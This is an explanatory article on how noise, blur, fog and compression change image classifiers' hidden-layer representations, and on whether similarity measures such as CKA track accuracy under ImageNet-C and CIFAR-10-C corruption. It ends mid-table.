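# What image corruptions do to the hidden layers of image classifiers, and whether representation structure outlasts accuracy

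## Corruption benchmarks, hidden layers and the question

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple calculations whose settings are learned from labelled pictures. Noise, blur, fog and heavy compression lower their accuracy, often on pictures that people can still label easily. Researchers call these changes common corruptions if they leave the correct label unchanged and are not designed to fool the classifier.

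Accuracy measures only whether a network's final label is correct. When a corrupted image gets the wrong label, the corruption may have scrambled the network's intermediate results from the start, or it may have left them mostly in order and pushed the image across a decision boundary at the last step. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the arrangement of images inside a network outlasts the accuracy of its labels.

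### From pixels to a class

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, usually enter at 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

The network transforms these numbers in stages called layers. In a convolutional network, each unit of the first layer multiplies the numbers in a small patch of the image by a set of weights, adds up the results and typically replaces a negative total with zero. The outputs, or activations, are the input to the next layer, which does the same with different weights, so each later layer draws on a larger area of the image. Transformers, the other common design, also work layer by layer, but they cut the image into patches and exchange information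 among them. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write the network as a composition, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁, where each f is one layer. The calculation up to layer l produces a vector of activations, z, which is that layer's representation of the image. A feature is one component of this vector, such as the output of a single unit or channel.

The final linear layer, the head, turns the last representation into class scores. For class k it computes

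score_k = w_k · z + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights, one for each component of z, and b_k is a constant. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that many of the experiments use, z has 512 components, so an ImageNet head holds 1,000 lists of 512 weights. The boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores tie, and because the scores are linear this boundary is flat. Training fixes the weights, usually on clean pictures, and they stay the same when a corrupted picture arrives. Everything a corruption does to the prediction, it does by moving z relative to boundaries that do not move.

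Representation structure is the arrangement of many such vectors relative to one another. In a well-trained network, pictures of frogs form a cluster in the last layer, and some clusters lie closer together than others. A corruption could in principle push every vector the same distance in the same direction. This would keep the arrangement intact but could still put many images on the wrong side of a boundary.

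Researchers commonly use a linear probe to find out what a layer contains. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) describe freezing the network, taking the representations from one place in it, and training a linear classifier on them. They credit the method to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who found that the probe's accuracy rose with depth in convolutional networks. Results on corrupted images depend strongly on which images the probe is trained on. Odonnat and colleagues train theirs on clean CIFAR-10 images and test them on corrupted ones, so the probe has the same difficulty as the network's own head. A refitted head is trained on representations of corrupted images while the rest of the network stays frozen, so it can adapt to the way the corruption has shifted them.

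### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The standard test images come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, generated by algorithm, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and named the result ImageNet-C. The types fall into four families:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured salt-and-pepper effect that bit errors can cause.
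- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption type comes at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (harsh), which makes 75 corrupted versions of every picture and 3.75 million images in all. CIFAR-10-C follows the same plan. In the data release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), the file for each corruption holds the 10,000 test images at all five severities. Every corrupted image has a clean original, which makes it easy to compare their hidden-layer representations directly.

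Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. The benchmark is meant to measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, and training on the test corruptions would make a network look more robust than it is. Researchers may train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Refitting a head deliberately breaks the no-training rule, so the resulting accuracy should be used to assess what the frozen layers still contain, not as a benchmark score.

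Gaussian noise is the simplest corruption to write down. With pixel values x scaled to run from 0 to 1, the corrupted value is

x′ = clip(x + ε, 0, 1), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

The code draws a separate ε for every pixel and colour channel from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which is determined by the severity level. It then clips results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The σ values below and the JPEG compression values beside them come from YAMLE, a software library that adapts the authors' corruption code.

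| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise σ, ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise σ, CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| JPEG quality setting, ImageNet-C | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| JPEG quality setting, CIFAR-10-C | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

The same severity level represents different amounts of corruption on the two benchmarks. The harshest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, at σ = 0.10, falls between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. From severity 1 to severity 5, σ also grows nearly fivefold on ImageNet-C but only two and a half times on CIFAR-10-C. A finding that a layer property survives severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C is therefore much weaker than the same finding on ImageNet-C.

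The assumption that the label stays correct also becomes less reliable at severity 5, the top of the ImageNet-C scale. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, leaves out this level because the corruption often hides the object. No hidden layer can recover an object that is no longer visible in the pixels, so an error on such an image is little evidence about the network.

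Common corruptions also differ from adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes to make a particular classifier fail. Corruption benchmarks measure average performance on images damaged without reference to the classifier, while adversarial tests measure worst-case performance when each image may be changed only slightly.

### How the benchmarks score a network

The simplest measure of the damage from corruption is the robustness gap, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on corrupted ones. The gap has to be read alongside clean accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random has a gap of zero.

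Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted one number across corruptions of unequal difficulty (fog tends to hide an object more than added brightness does), so they divide by the errors of a reference network. They chose AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. For a given corruption, let E₁ to E₅ be a classifier's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ those of AlexNet. The corruption error, in per cent, is

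CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

Suppose there were only two corruptions, fog and brightness, each at five severities. Under fog, a classifier has error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, which add up to 250, and AlexNet's add up to 350. The corruption error for fog is 250/350, or 71.4. Under brightness, the classifier's error rates add up to 150 and AlexNet's to 300, which gives 50. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the two, 60.7. This means that the classifier's error rates are about three-fifths of AlexNet's. The mCE is easy to misread as the classifier's own error rate, which averages 40% across the ten settings (400/10).

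A network can also get a low mCE from high clean accuracy alone, so Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE. It subtracts each network's clean error from its error on corrupted images, then compares the resulting increase with AlexNet's. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, well below AlexNet's 100, but a relative mCE of 105.0. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images because it was more accurate overall, and corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

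Scores have improved since, though the loss in accuracy remains large. Yang and colleagues list ResNet-50 at 75.7% clean accuracy with the same mCE of 76.7, and ConvNeXt-Base, a later convolutional design with a modern training recipe, at 84.0% with an mCE of 53.6. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports even lower mCEs of 42.5 for its own CPolyNeXt-L and 42.6 for the larger CAFormer-B36. The baseline Yang and colleagues use to compare training methods labels 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly. If that baseline is their ResNet-50, as seems likely, its robustness gap is between 36 and 37 points.

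Accuracy under individual corruptions can differ widely from the average. In *ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained on clean images fell from 86.3% accuracy to an average of 70.2% on CIFAR-10-C across all corruption types and severities. Its accuracy was 84.2% under brightness, 62.4% under Gaussian noise and 52.3% under glass blur. (The paper's "mCE" is 100 minus the average accuracy, without dividing by AlexNet's error, so it is not comparable with the ImageNet-C mCE figures.) The accuracy of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, varies even more. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C is 55.0% under brightness and 13.0% under Gaussian noise.

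### Three claims about what survives

The idea that a network's internal structure is tougher than its accuracy tends to run together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One reading of the claim that representation structure outlasts accuracy is that structure degrades more slowly as corruption severity rises. A researcher can test this by measuring both in a single network at each severity and comparing the two curves. The structural curve might come from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how alike two sets of representations are in their pairwise similarities. The curves are hard to compare because they have different units and different minimum values. Guessing gets about 10% right on ten classes, and the lowest similarity score in practice need not be zero. One curve can therefore look flatter than the other just because their scales have different minimums.

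Refitting the head is the natural way to test whether the representation still contains the information needed to classify the images. If a new linear layer, trained on representations of corrupted images, labels new corrupted images well, then the information was there and the original head was failing to use it. Structure can change drastically without any loss of this information. If a corruption stretched the representations a hundredfold along one direction and left the others alone, the pairwise similarities would change a great deal, but a refitted head could shrink the weights on that direction and separate the classes exactly as before. Conversely, images may keep their arrangement by background colour or overall brightness while the finer differences between a cat and a dog disappear, so a structural score can stay fairly high when little information remains that any head could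 use to classify them. A poor result from a refitted head is harder to interpret than a good one, since the information may remain in a form that no linear layer can extract.

The last claim, and the one with the most practical interest, is that measuring structure can show which networks will be robust. Testing it requires many networks, to see whether those with better structural scores also have higher corrupted accuracy or smaller gaps. Slow decay of structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction. If every network in a collection kept 90% of its structure at severity 3 while their accuracies ranged from 40% to 70%, structure would outlast accuracy in all of them but would not predict which were more accurate. If structure collapsed faster than accuracy in every network, but furthest in the least robust ones, it would predict robustness very well.

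A structural measure also has to predict robustness better than easily obtained measures do, above all clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that clean accuracy accounts for most of the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet. It does misrank some networks, and a measure of the hidden layers would have to predict these exceptions. DenseNet-121, for example, had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7). Large recent models show a wider discrepancy. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on several frozen networks' representations of clean ImageNet images. SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, reached 89.1% accuracy on clean images and an ImageNet-C error score of 30.0. Their own DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, was slightly less accurate on clean images (88.4%) but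 had a much lower ImageNet-C error score (19.6).

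## Measures of how much structure survives

To find out what a corruption does to a hidden layer, researchers pass n images through the network and record the layer's representation of each, then repeat the process with corrupted copies of the same images. This gives two tables, X for the clean images and Y for the corrupted ones. Each table has n rows, one per image, and d columns, one per feature, and row i of both tables corresponds to the same original image. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so any difference between X and Y comes from the corruption.

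Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, apply this paired design to brain scans. They took 95 brain-tumour cases with four types of MRI scan each and added seven kinds of artifact, including noise, blur and ghost images, at five settings. They ran the 13,300 corrupted scans and the 380 clean originals through five frozen networks. The design needs no labels or head, but it does require reducing two large tables to one number, which always discards some information.

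### Cosine similarity, one image at a time

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between an image's clean representation x and its corrupted representation y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching components) and |x| is the length of x. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually average the cosine over all the images.

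The cosine between an image's clean and corrupted representations ignores their length, so it would stay at 1 if a corruption halved every activation. It also compares each image only with its own clean version, so it cannot show whether frogs still lie closer to other frogs than to trucks. And it depends on the origin, so adding the same vector to every corrupted representation changes the cosine even though the distances between the corrupted images stay the same.

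### Linear CKA on four images

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two representations arrange the whole set of images. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks, and most later work uses its linear form.

The calculation starts by subtracting each column's mean, separately in X and Y, so that both sets of representations are centred on zero. The next step is to take the dot product of every pair of images. This gives an n × n table K for the clean images, with K_ij = x_i · x_j, and a matching table L for the corrupted ones. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as two long vectors:

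CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√Σ K_ij² × √Σ L_ij²)

Each sum runs over all n² cells. A score of 1 means the pairwise similarities are identical up to a common scale factor. CKA stays the same if a corruption shifts all the representations by the same vector, rotates them, or stretches them equally in every direction.

Suppose a layer has only two features. The first follows the brightness of the background, and the second separates frogs from trucks. Four images have these representations, which are already centred:

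- Bright frog: (3, 1)
- Dark frog: (−3, 1)
- Bright truck: (3, −1)
- Dark truck: (−3, −1)

One hypothetical corruption sets the class feature to zero in every image, and another sets the brightness feature to zero. The dot products fall into four groups, each filling four of the 16 cells.

| Pair of images | Clean | Class feature erased | Brightness feature erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image with itself | 10 | 9 | 1 |
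| Same class, different brightness | −8 | −9 | 1 |
| Same brightness, different class | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Different in both | −10 | −9 | −1 |

When the corruption erases the class feature, the numerator is 4 × (90 + 72 + 72 + 90) = 1,296. The squares of the clean cells add up to 1,312, whose square root is 36.2, and the squares of the corrupted cells add up to 1,296, whose square root is 36. CKA is therefore 1,296 / (36.2 × 36) = 0.99. When the corruption erases the brightness feature, the numerator is 4 × (10 − 8 − 8 + 10) = 16, the square root for the corrupted cells is 4, and CKA is 16 / (36.2 × 4) = 0.11.

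Here, the higher CKA score goes with worse classification. At a CKA of 0.99, the bright frog and the bright truck are at the same point, so no classifier can tell them apart, whereas at 0.11 a straight line still separates frogs from trucks perfectly.

### Distances, neighbours and clusters

Another measure compares the order of the distances between images. A researcher computes the distance between every pair of clean images, does the same for the corrupted images, and takes the Spearman correlation of the two lists, which depends only on ranks. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) uses this calculation with cosine distance, 1 − cos(x_i, x_j), to compare two halves of one representation's features, but it works equally well for comparing a clean set with a corrupted one. The score stays at 1 if all the distances shrink but keep their order. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of the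 pairs contain images from different classes, so the score mostly reflects how the classes lie relative to one another.

Nearest-neighbour overlap looks at a much smaller scale. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, find the ten nearest neighbours of each image in both tables and divide the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either:

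overlap_i = |N_i(X) ∩ N_i(Y)| / |N_i(X) ∪ N_i(Y)|

The final score is the average overlap across images. An image that keeps nine of its ten neighbours scores 9/11, or 0.82, and one that keeps five scores 5/15, or 0.33. Changes beyond the tenth neighbour have no effect. The overlap also falls when an image of a frog swaps some of its frog neighbours for other frogs, although this doesn't harm classification.

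Cluster scores bring in the labels. An algorithm such as k-means first groups the representations without seeing any labels. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Homogeneity measures how much the clusters reduce uncertainty about the class:

homogeneity = 1 − H(class | cluster) / H(class)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is 0 if the clusters give no information about the class and 1 if each cluster contains a single class. Suppose 50 frogs and 50 trucks form two clusters of 50, each with 45 images of one class and five of the other. Purity is then 0.90, but homogeneity is only 0.53. Both scores tend to rise with the number of clusters, and both are perfect when every image has a cluster to itself, so comparisons need a fixed number. Neither score falls when one class splits into several clusters, or when whole clusters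 trade places.

### Effective dimension

A corruption might also squeeze the representations into fewer directions. Two measures of effective dimension test for this, and both start from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of a centred table, which give the spread of the representations along successive perpendicular directions. The variance along each direction is proportional to λ = σ². The participation ratio is

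PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

As Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, note, it equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction. It reaches its maximum, the number of directions with any variance at all, when they share the variance equally. RankMe uses the singular values themselves. It converts them to shares, p_j = σ_j / Σ σ, and computes

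RankMe = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

Because the participation ratio squares the singular values first, the strongest directions count for more in it than in RankMe.

Both numbers describe a single set of representations, so researchers compute them separately for X and Y and compare the results. Neither depends on which directions carry the variance. Mielcarz and colleagues found many conditions in which CKA fell substantially while RankMe barely changed, meaning that the artifacts changed how the scans' representations were arranged without much reducing the number of dimensions they occupied. RankMe also cannot exceed the number of images or the number of features, whichever is smaller. With 95 scans and networks of 512 to 2,048 features, the limit was 95, and Mielcarz and colleagues advise comparing each network only with its own clean baseline.

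Applying all these measures to the four images shows how far they can differ.

| Measure | Clean | Class feature erased | Brightness feature erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with clean | 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Linear CKA with clean | 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Rank correlation of cosine distances | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Overlap of the single nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Purity, two tightest clusters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
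| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 1 | 1 |
| RankMe | 1.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the best linear classifier | 100% | 50% | 100% |

All four measures that compare a corrupted set with the clean set give a better score to the corruption that makes classification impossible, and the two dimension measures do not distinguish between the corruptions. Purity ranks the corruptions correctly, but it is only 0.5 for the clean set, even though the classes there are perfectly separable. It is this low because the tightest clusters follow brightness.

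The example is deliberately harsh because brightness accounts for nine times as much variance as class, a ratio more plausible early in a network than at the end. When Kornblith and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random starts, the networks' last hidden layers shared a space of about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes. Where class differences supply most of the variance, a classifier's structural scores and accuracy are more likely to rise and fall together.

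### Known faults of CKA

The results in the example follow from how CKA weights directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that it compares every direction of variation in X with every direction in Y and weights each comparison by the product of their variances. A direction with nine times the variance therefore counts 81 times as much when both sets share it. In Raju's experiments, removing only the highest-variance direction from a representation cut its CKA with the original to 0.27. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which deleting low-variance directions hardly changed CKA but substantially reduced the accuracy of linear probes.

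CKA also reads too high when there are few images and many features. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 table with other random tables of 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The tables had nothing in common, yet CKA climbed towards 1 as the columns multiplied. The diagonal of K and L is responsible. An image's dot product with itself is always positive, and with enough features it swamps the dot products between different images. For two unrelated random tables with P features each, a formula that Murphy and colleagues quote reduces to

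CKA ≈ P / (P + n + 1)

This is 0.79 with 768 features and 200 images, and 0.05 with the 512 features of ResNet-18 and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

A debiased estimator of CKA removes this effect. It ranges from −1 to 1 and stayed near zero for the random tables. The correction matters for work on corruption because noise can itself inflate the ordinary score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of representations averaged over generated tokens, reports that adding random noise raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. But according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), the usual correction can give scores that are far too low, even for perfectly aligned representations, when researchers sample both the images and the units. Recording every unit of a layer avoids the error from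 sampling units, but keeping only a random subset of channels to save memory brings it back.

CKA can also collapse while classification stays the same. Davari and colleagues took a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network's last-layer representations of 10,000 images and fitted a linear classifier that got about 91% of them right. They then moved a group of the representations in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered sets quickly fell to about zero, although the same classifier still labelled more than 90% of each set correctly. Moving a single image far enough also lowered CKA. They proved that, as the distance grows, CKA approaches a limit that contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of images in the smaller group (moved or unmoved), which is why moving so few images can have this effect. For one image in 10,000, the factor is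 about 0.0001. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a related result, that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

These alterations were artificial, and Davari and colleagues say they may never arise in many applications. There is also evidence of the opposite mismatch under realistic corruption. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 frozen networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other degradation. Measured by CKA, the representations of networks trained on satellite and aerial images moved less than those of networks trained on ImageNet, but they lost just as much information about the task.

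### CKA and linear readouts

CKA remains popular partly because it matches corresponding layers across networks much more reliably than older measures do. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random starts, then checked whether each layer of one network was most similar to the corresponding layer of another. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 15.1% with the best variant of canonical correlation analysis, a method that gives strong and weak directions equal weight.

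Harvey and colleagues also interpret CKA in terms of linear readouts. They take a target z, which can be any list of n numbers, one per image, and fit one set of weights to predict z from X and another to predict it from Y, with a penalty on large weights. With this penalty, the best weights for X are proportional to Xᵀz, so the prediction from X is proportional to XXᵀz, which is Kz. The prediction from Y is likewise proportional to Lz. The dot product of the two predictions, zᵀKLz, measures their agreement. Averaged over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it becomes the sum of K_ij L_ij over all cells, which is the numerator of CKA. Linear CKA is therefore the average agreement between the best linear readouts of the two sets, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses a closely related measure, the average difference between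 such readouts.

This result links geometry to function, but it differs from classification under corruption in two ways. First, it averages over all possible targets, of which the class labels are only a few, and the weight penalty favours targets that follow high-variance directions. In the four-image example, the readout of brightness is nine times as strong as the readout of class. Second, Harvey and colleagues fit separate weights to each set, whereas a network under corruption keeps its original head, which can fail on the corrupted set even when CKA is high.

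### Similar representations, different predictions

Klabunde and colleagues found a case in which the similarity of networks' representations did not match the agreement between their predictions. They compared networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations on the same images, using the layer just before the head. For the most robust ImageNet networks, they separated the images on which a pair of networks predicted the same class from those on which the predictions differed. If similarity matched agreement, the representations would be less alike on the second group.

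Three measures gave the opposite result, with greater similarity for the images with disagreeing predictions. These were CKA, the Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible), and a measure of how similar the two sets are in topology. All three are based on the arrangement as a whole. Only nearest-neighbour overlap was lower for the images with disagreeing predictions, and the medians differed by less than one neighbour in ten.

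Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the heads. When they replaced each head with a new linear layer trained on ordinary ImageNet images, the networks agreed more often, although the new heads were less accurate and less robust. The result does not apply directly to common corruptions, where one network with one head sees two versions of an image. Part of the CKA result could also be an artefact if the group of disagreeing images was smaller, because ordinary CKA gives higher values on smaller sets. Even so, agreement among three global measures does not guarantee that they track the predictions. There is also no obvious better choice, since *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that no measure consistently beat the others in tests against differences in behaviour.

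### Retention and the choice of floor

Comparing the decay of structure with that of accuracy requires a common scale, especially since CKA's numerical values, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) remarks, have no intuitive meaning. One way to get such a scale is to ask what share of the clean value remains, counting from the value the measure would take if nothing survived. This is retention:

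retention = (corrupted value − floor) / (clean value − floor)

With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%, so a network that falls from 80% to 50% keeps (50 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 57%, of its above-chance accuracy.

The floor for cosine similarity is the typical cosine between unrelated images, which can be far above zero. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) computed the cosine between all pairs of 5,000 images from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. The average was 0.47 for CLIP's image network, 0.56 for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and 0.99 for a ResNet with random weights. The representations occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives a lower average for CLIP on COCO, about 0.3, which drops to zero when the mean representation is subtracted. In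 *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same crowding and remove it by rescaling the directions to equal variance before comparing angles.

Suppose corruption lowers the average cosine between clean and corrupted versions of an image from 1 to 0.75, while accuracy falls from 80% to 50% as above.

| Floor for the cosine | Retention of cosine similarity | Retention of accuracy |
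|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 57% |
| 0.30 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.47 | 53% | 57% |

Every row uses the same network and images. Structure seems to outlast accuracy by a wide margin when the floor is set to zero, but it decays slightly faster than accuracy when the floor is the one Liang and colleagues measured for CLIP.

CKA also needs a floor, but the formula for random tables can give one that is too high. BrainIAC, one of the networks in the MRI study, had 768 features and 95 scans, for which the formula gives 0.89, yet its CKA came close to zero under some artifacts. The formula assumes independent features with equal variance. When a few strong directions dominate, a layer behaves as if it had far fewer features, and its floor is much lower. It is better to shuffle the rows of Y, so that each clean image is matched with the corrupted version of a different image, and compute CKA again. Murphy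 and colleagues recommend such shuffled controls alongside random ones. Repeating the shuffle at every severity makes sense because a corruption that makes the network's representations of all images similar can raise the floor, and a floor measured on clean images would then overstate retention.

Retention sets each measure's floor to 0% and its clean value to 100%, but the percentages in between are not directly comparable across measures. If the frog and truck clusters were perfect on clean images, the corrupted purity of 0.90 would be a retention of 80%, since purity has a floor of 0.50 here. Homogeneity, with a floor of zero, would give 53% for the same clusters. Retention works least well for effective dimension, because noise can add variance in new directions and push retention above 100%. A difference of a few percentage points between the retention of structure and of accuracy therefore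 means little unless it holds across several measures.

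## How noise changes activations from the first layer to the last

Gaussian noise averages to zero in the pixels, but its effect on the activations after one layer of a typical network does not. Random changes to pixel values can therefore shift a layer's activations in a consistent direction.

### Gaussian noise through one filter

Suppose a convolutional filter has weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant that it adds to the weighted total of its patch. If every pixel carries independent noise with standard deviation s, the total changes by Σ w_i ε_i. Variances of independent terms add, so this change has variance s² Σ w_i², and its standard deviation is

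τ = s × |w|

where |w| = √Σ w_i² is the filter's norm. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, give the same rule for noise energy, which a filter multiplies by its squared norm. A filter that averages a 7 × 7 patch has 49 weights of 1/49 and a norm of 1/7, so it cuts the noise sevenfold. A filter with a norm of 2 doubles it. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, treat the more general case of noise that is correlated between pixels, where the covariance of the noise enters the norm. Averaging helps less there, because neighbouring errors no longer cancel.

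With s = 0.1 and a norm of 2, τ is 0.2. The total then goes through the ReLU, the operation that replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose the filter responds to edges and the patch is plain sky, so that the clean total is exactly zero. Noise makes the total positive half the time and negative half the time. The ReLU keeps the positive half and sets the rest to zero, so the mean output rises from 0 to

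τ / √(2π) = 0.2 / 2.51 ≈ 0.08

For a clean total a, the upward shift is τφ(a/τ) − |a|Φ(−|a|/τ), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The shift is always positive and is largest at a = 0.

| Clean total before the ReLU | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean output with noise | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.080 | 0.217 | 0.402 |

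Noise therefore switches on filters that were close to responding and barely changes the average output of those that were already responding strongly. When a filter's total on the clean image is zero, the shift is proportional to s. For this filter, it would be 0.06 at severity 1 of ImageNet-C (σ = 0.08) and 0.30 at severity 5 (σ = 0.38), ignoring the clipping of pixel values. Clipping also causes a shift, because a black pixel can only get brighter. Noise with σ = 0.1 raises a black pixel's mean value by 0.04.

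The output in the sky example also varies around its new mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Later layers combine many positions, and ResNet-18 ends by averaging each channel over a 7 × 7 grid. Averaging 49 independent outputs would leave the mean at 0.08 but cut the standard deviation to 0.12/7, or about 0.017. The random variation, which started out larger than the shift, would then be about a fifth of it. The real reduction is smaller because neighbouring outputs share pixels. The ReLU's shift remains after averaging because it has the same sign everywhere, while the random errors differ from place to place and partly cancel.

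Kim and colleagues prove that averaging k noisy values introduces no bias and divides the variance by k, provided the noise averages to zero. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small window, adds a positive bias. If four activations are equal and carry independent Gaussian noise, the largest is on average about one standard deviation too high. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five small datasets and replaced the max pooling near the input with average pooling. Accuracy on noisy test images rose on all five datasets, but the gains varied. It rose from 27.3% to 43.1% for classifying types of aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for bird species.

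The next layer combines these shifts from many channels using positive and negative weights, so they can partly cancel or build up. Many convolutional networks also standardise each channel, but at test time they normally use means and variances stored during training, so the shift remains unless someone recomputes those statistics on corrupted images. The shift also varies between images, because a photograph with a lot of sky has more filter outputs near zero than one full of foliage.

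*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) compared the filter outputs of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, for a clean and a noisy picture of a Persian cat. The noise caused many activations in the first layer. The last convolutional layer's outputs did not look especially noisy, but they differed greatly from those for the clean image. The comparison was made by eye and covered only this one picture.

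### Blur, fog and lost contrast

Other corruptions remove or rescale the signal. Dodge and Karam lowered contrast by blending each image with plain grey, x′ = (1 − α)x + αg. An edge filter's weights typically sum to about zero, so it does not respond to the grey, and its response to the image is multiplied by 1 − α. The filter's added constant stays the same. If an edge contributes 0.5 to a filter whose constant is −0.3, the clean output is 0.2. At half contrast the edge contributes 0.25, the total is −0.05, and the ReLU returns zero, so the filter no longer responds to the edge even though it is still in the image.

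Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, so wide areas of colour survive but one-pixel stripes merge into grey. Fog also lowers contrast and adds a pale layer that varies gradually across the picture.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares corruptions by the frequencies they affect. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across the image, high frequencies carry fine detail, and natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted version and transformed the difference. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a natural image. Many kinds of blur remove or alter high frequencies,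 whereas fog and contrast loss act mainly on low ones.

Several versions of the same convolutional network were trained to test whether frequency affects classification. One was trained on images with added Gaussian noise. Another had a low-pass filter in front, which removed the finest detail from every image, and a third had a high-pass filter, which removed the broadest variation. The accuracies below are averages over the five severity levels of CIFAR-10-C.

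| Training or front end | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast |
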